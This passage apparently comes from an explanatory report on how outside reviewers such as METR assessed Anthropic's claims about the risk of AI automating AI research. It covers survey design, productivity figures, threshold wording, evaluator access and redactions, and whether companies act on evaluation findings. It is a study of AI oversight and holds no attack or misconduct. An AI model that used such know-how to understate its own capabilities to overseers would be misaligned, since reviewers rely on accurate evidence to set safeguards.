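The first problem alone would make the survey inadequate as evidence for a "very low" risk. All 16 people would have chosen the same answer whether they privately put the chance at 1% or 40%, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A bigger sample would not have helped, because even a thousand answers of "under 50%" would be consistent with any figure below 50%. This is presumably why METR rated the sample size as only a minor problem.

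METR also called the selective follow-up minor. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and they gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the follow-up arguably deserves more weight, because it changed the result from five dissenters in 16 to none. Suppose four people misread the question, and two wrongly answered "likely" and two "unlikely". Contacting only those who answered "likely" corrects their mistakes but leaves the other two. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by contacting everyone, or a random selection.

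The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and employees read at the start that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the next level above ASL-3. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording made people somewhat more likely to give the answer that ruled the ability out.

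The survey also took the place of elicitation. Employees guessed what Opus 4.6 might achieve with better software, but nobody built that software and tested the model with it. METR was especially skeptical of guesses about models that people had not used much. Leaving out "modest" made the result look stronger, because someone who expected a replacement only after major improvements would also have answered "unlikely". The question covered the next three months, while Anthropic planned to publish risk reports every three to six months.

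METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long participants had used the model and what access they had. It also suggested adding an answer option such as "under 1%", or letting people give any percentage. These changes would make a survey more informative but would not make employees good judges of AI's effect on their work. METR doubts such answers because of its experience running randomized trials on programmers' productivity.

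### When employees report large gains

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In October 2026, Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in improving its models had sped up by a factor of about two.

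Both figures could be right. Suppose employees spend half the time needed for an advance working and the other half waiting for computers to train and test models. If the employees become 12 times as fast and the computers stay the same, the company advances about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

The same ambiguity affects the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would value its AI systems as much as having every technical employee work four hours for every hour they work now, without AI and without burning out. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely. An auditor who sees a productivity figure should look for the exact question behind it, since "faster" may refer to one task, a person's whole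 job or the company's progress.

### METR's three grades

METR grades each major claim in a report on three things. **Analytical rigor** is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about its strength. **Adequacy of information** is whether the developer explains the evidence clearly. **Agreement** is whether METR thinks there is strong support for the claim, from the report or elsewhere.

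For rigor and information, a claim gets "sufficient" if METR found no problems or only minor ones. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. The updated review gives these grades:

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
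| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
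| If confidence in the model's inability falls, risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low. It was uncertain whether the second claim followed from the first, so it must have had other reasons for accepting the risk rating.

METR had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. The lack of public reports is good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide, but weaker evidence against a large speedup inside one company, which outsiders might not notice.

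METR wrote that it would likely disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. Much of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model, so a reader in February had less reason to accept the rating than METR had in April.

The grades also depend on evidence from outside the published argument. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion, and outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right. Its finding of no critical issues can therefore make the argument sound more adequate than it is. Without that evidence, METR says, it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the same issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. An auditor who wants to judge only the published argument should grade it before looking at outside evidence.

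For the February claim, an auditor could write this verdict:

> The claim is unsupported as published. The main evidence cannot distinguish a 1% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher from a 49% chance. The argument also does not address large speedups that fall short of full automation. Later evidence from outside the report makes the claim probably true for Opus 4.6, but it does not extend to Mythos Preview.

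### The August claim of less than a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of July 15. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since the previous report. Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The doubling condition covers AI that greatly accelerates research without doing all of it, a case METR had found missing from the February argument.

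A numerical threshold makes the claim easier to check, but it also means that small differences in wording have large consequences. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

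METR used figures from the private report to calculate what one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied, and Brinsa gives the result as 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were as wide as the range METR later gave for its own benchmark estimate, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair summary on its own.

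In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

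The threshold still matters because Anthropic intended to have stronger protections in place by the time its models reached it. If the July models had crossed it, those protections were already due. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have thought Anthropic had time to prepare them.

### What METR found in the autumn

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They said that 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

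Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
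| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models, so the real uncertainty is greater. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A slow period before October 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it is.

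The conclusion also depends on which models the analysis includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. The released models alone could support that view. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, so it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

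METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, then by that guess AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two could therefore depend on whether the threshold counts the total speedup or only AI's share. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the models had apparently crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as METR's verdict.

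METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. This supports the "low" rating. It also confirms that METR was right in the spring to separate acceleration from full automation, since METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast with models that still couldn't do the most important work alone.

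News reports simplified the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate, however, concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

If the estimate is right, assessments also go out of date faster. METR gave its verdict on the July 15 models almost four months later, and in that time Anthropic's models would have improved as much as they once did in more than seven months. Six months between risk reports would now cover about a year of progress at the old rate.

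### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR had far more access in the autumn than in the spring, and Anthropic's control over publication also changed.

| | Review of the February report | Autumn assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review of the report | The private August report, scores of unreleased models, training data and forecasts |
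| Contact with staff | Written questions and a shared Slack channel | About 15 interviews during 11 weeks of work |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto publication or redact sensitive information | Could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could disclose | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything | Also whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

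METR mentions no veto in its statement of the new terms. This is an improvement, since METR said in the spring that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. A veto is worse than redaction because a company can use it to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, and readers may never learn there was a review. For the February report, Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way.

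The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic redacted nothing from the spring review, but METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of its evidence. In the autumn, METR saw much more that Anthropic considered secret, so there was more to redact. METR had recommended in the spring that Anthropic report indicators such as algorithmic efficiency (how much progress comes from better methods). By the autumn, METR could examine estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them from the public version.

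Anthropic announced the broader access on October 15, two months after METR began the work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company calls this "employee-like access" and explains that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment argument came out five days after the announcement but fell under the older terms.

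METR's "employee-like" access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion about this, so the check was neither passed nor failed.

Anthropic also states that evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged a pressure that is harder to remove: it might lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

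Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove details that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since publishing those details could increase the risk if faster AI progress is dangerous. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

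A second group of reviewers could examine the same evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. He accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Until someone else sees the evidence, an auditor should record the finding of a doubled pace as METR's judgment, supported in public mainly by benchmark scores.

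### Whether companies act on outside findings

A good outside review is of limited use if the company doesn't respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to such reviews. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

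The team classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

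The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company documented it publicly and credited the evaluation. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. Some companies have good reasons for silence, for example if describing a fix would help attackers find similar flaws. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so a customer or regulator has little basis for assuming that a published problem has been fixed.

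By the study's standard, correcting a report's text would not count as a response either. METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing survey answer and add the word "modest". These changes would make the February report more accurate, but they would not make a model safer or strengthen the evidence that it is safe. For that, Anthropic would have to adopt recommendations such as better surveys and published measures of progress.

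Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, company responses, fixes, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. An auditor can already apply part of this by listing each outside finding, the change the company says it made, and whether anyone then retested the system.
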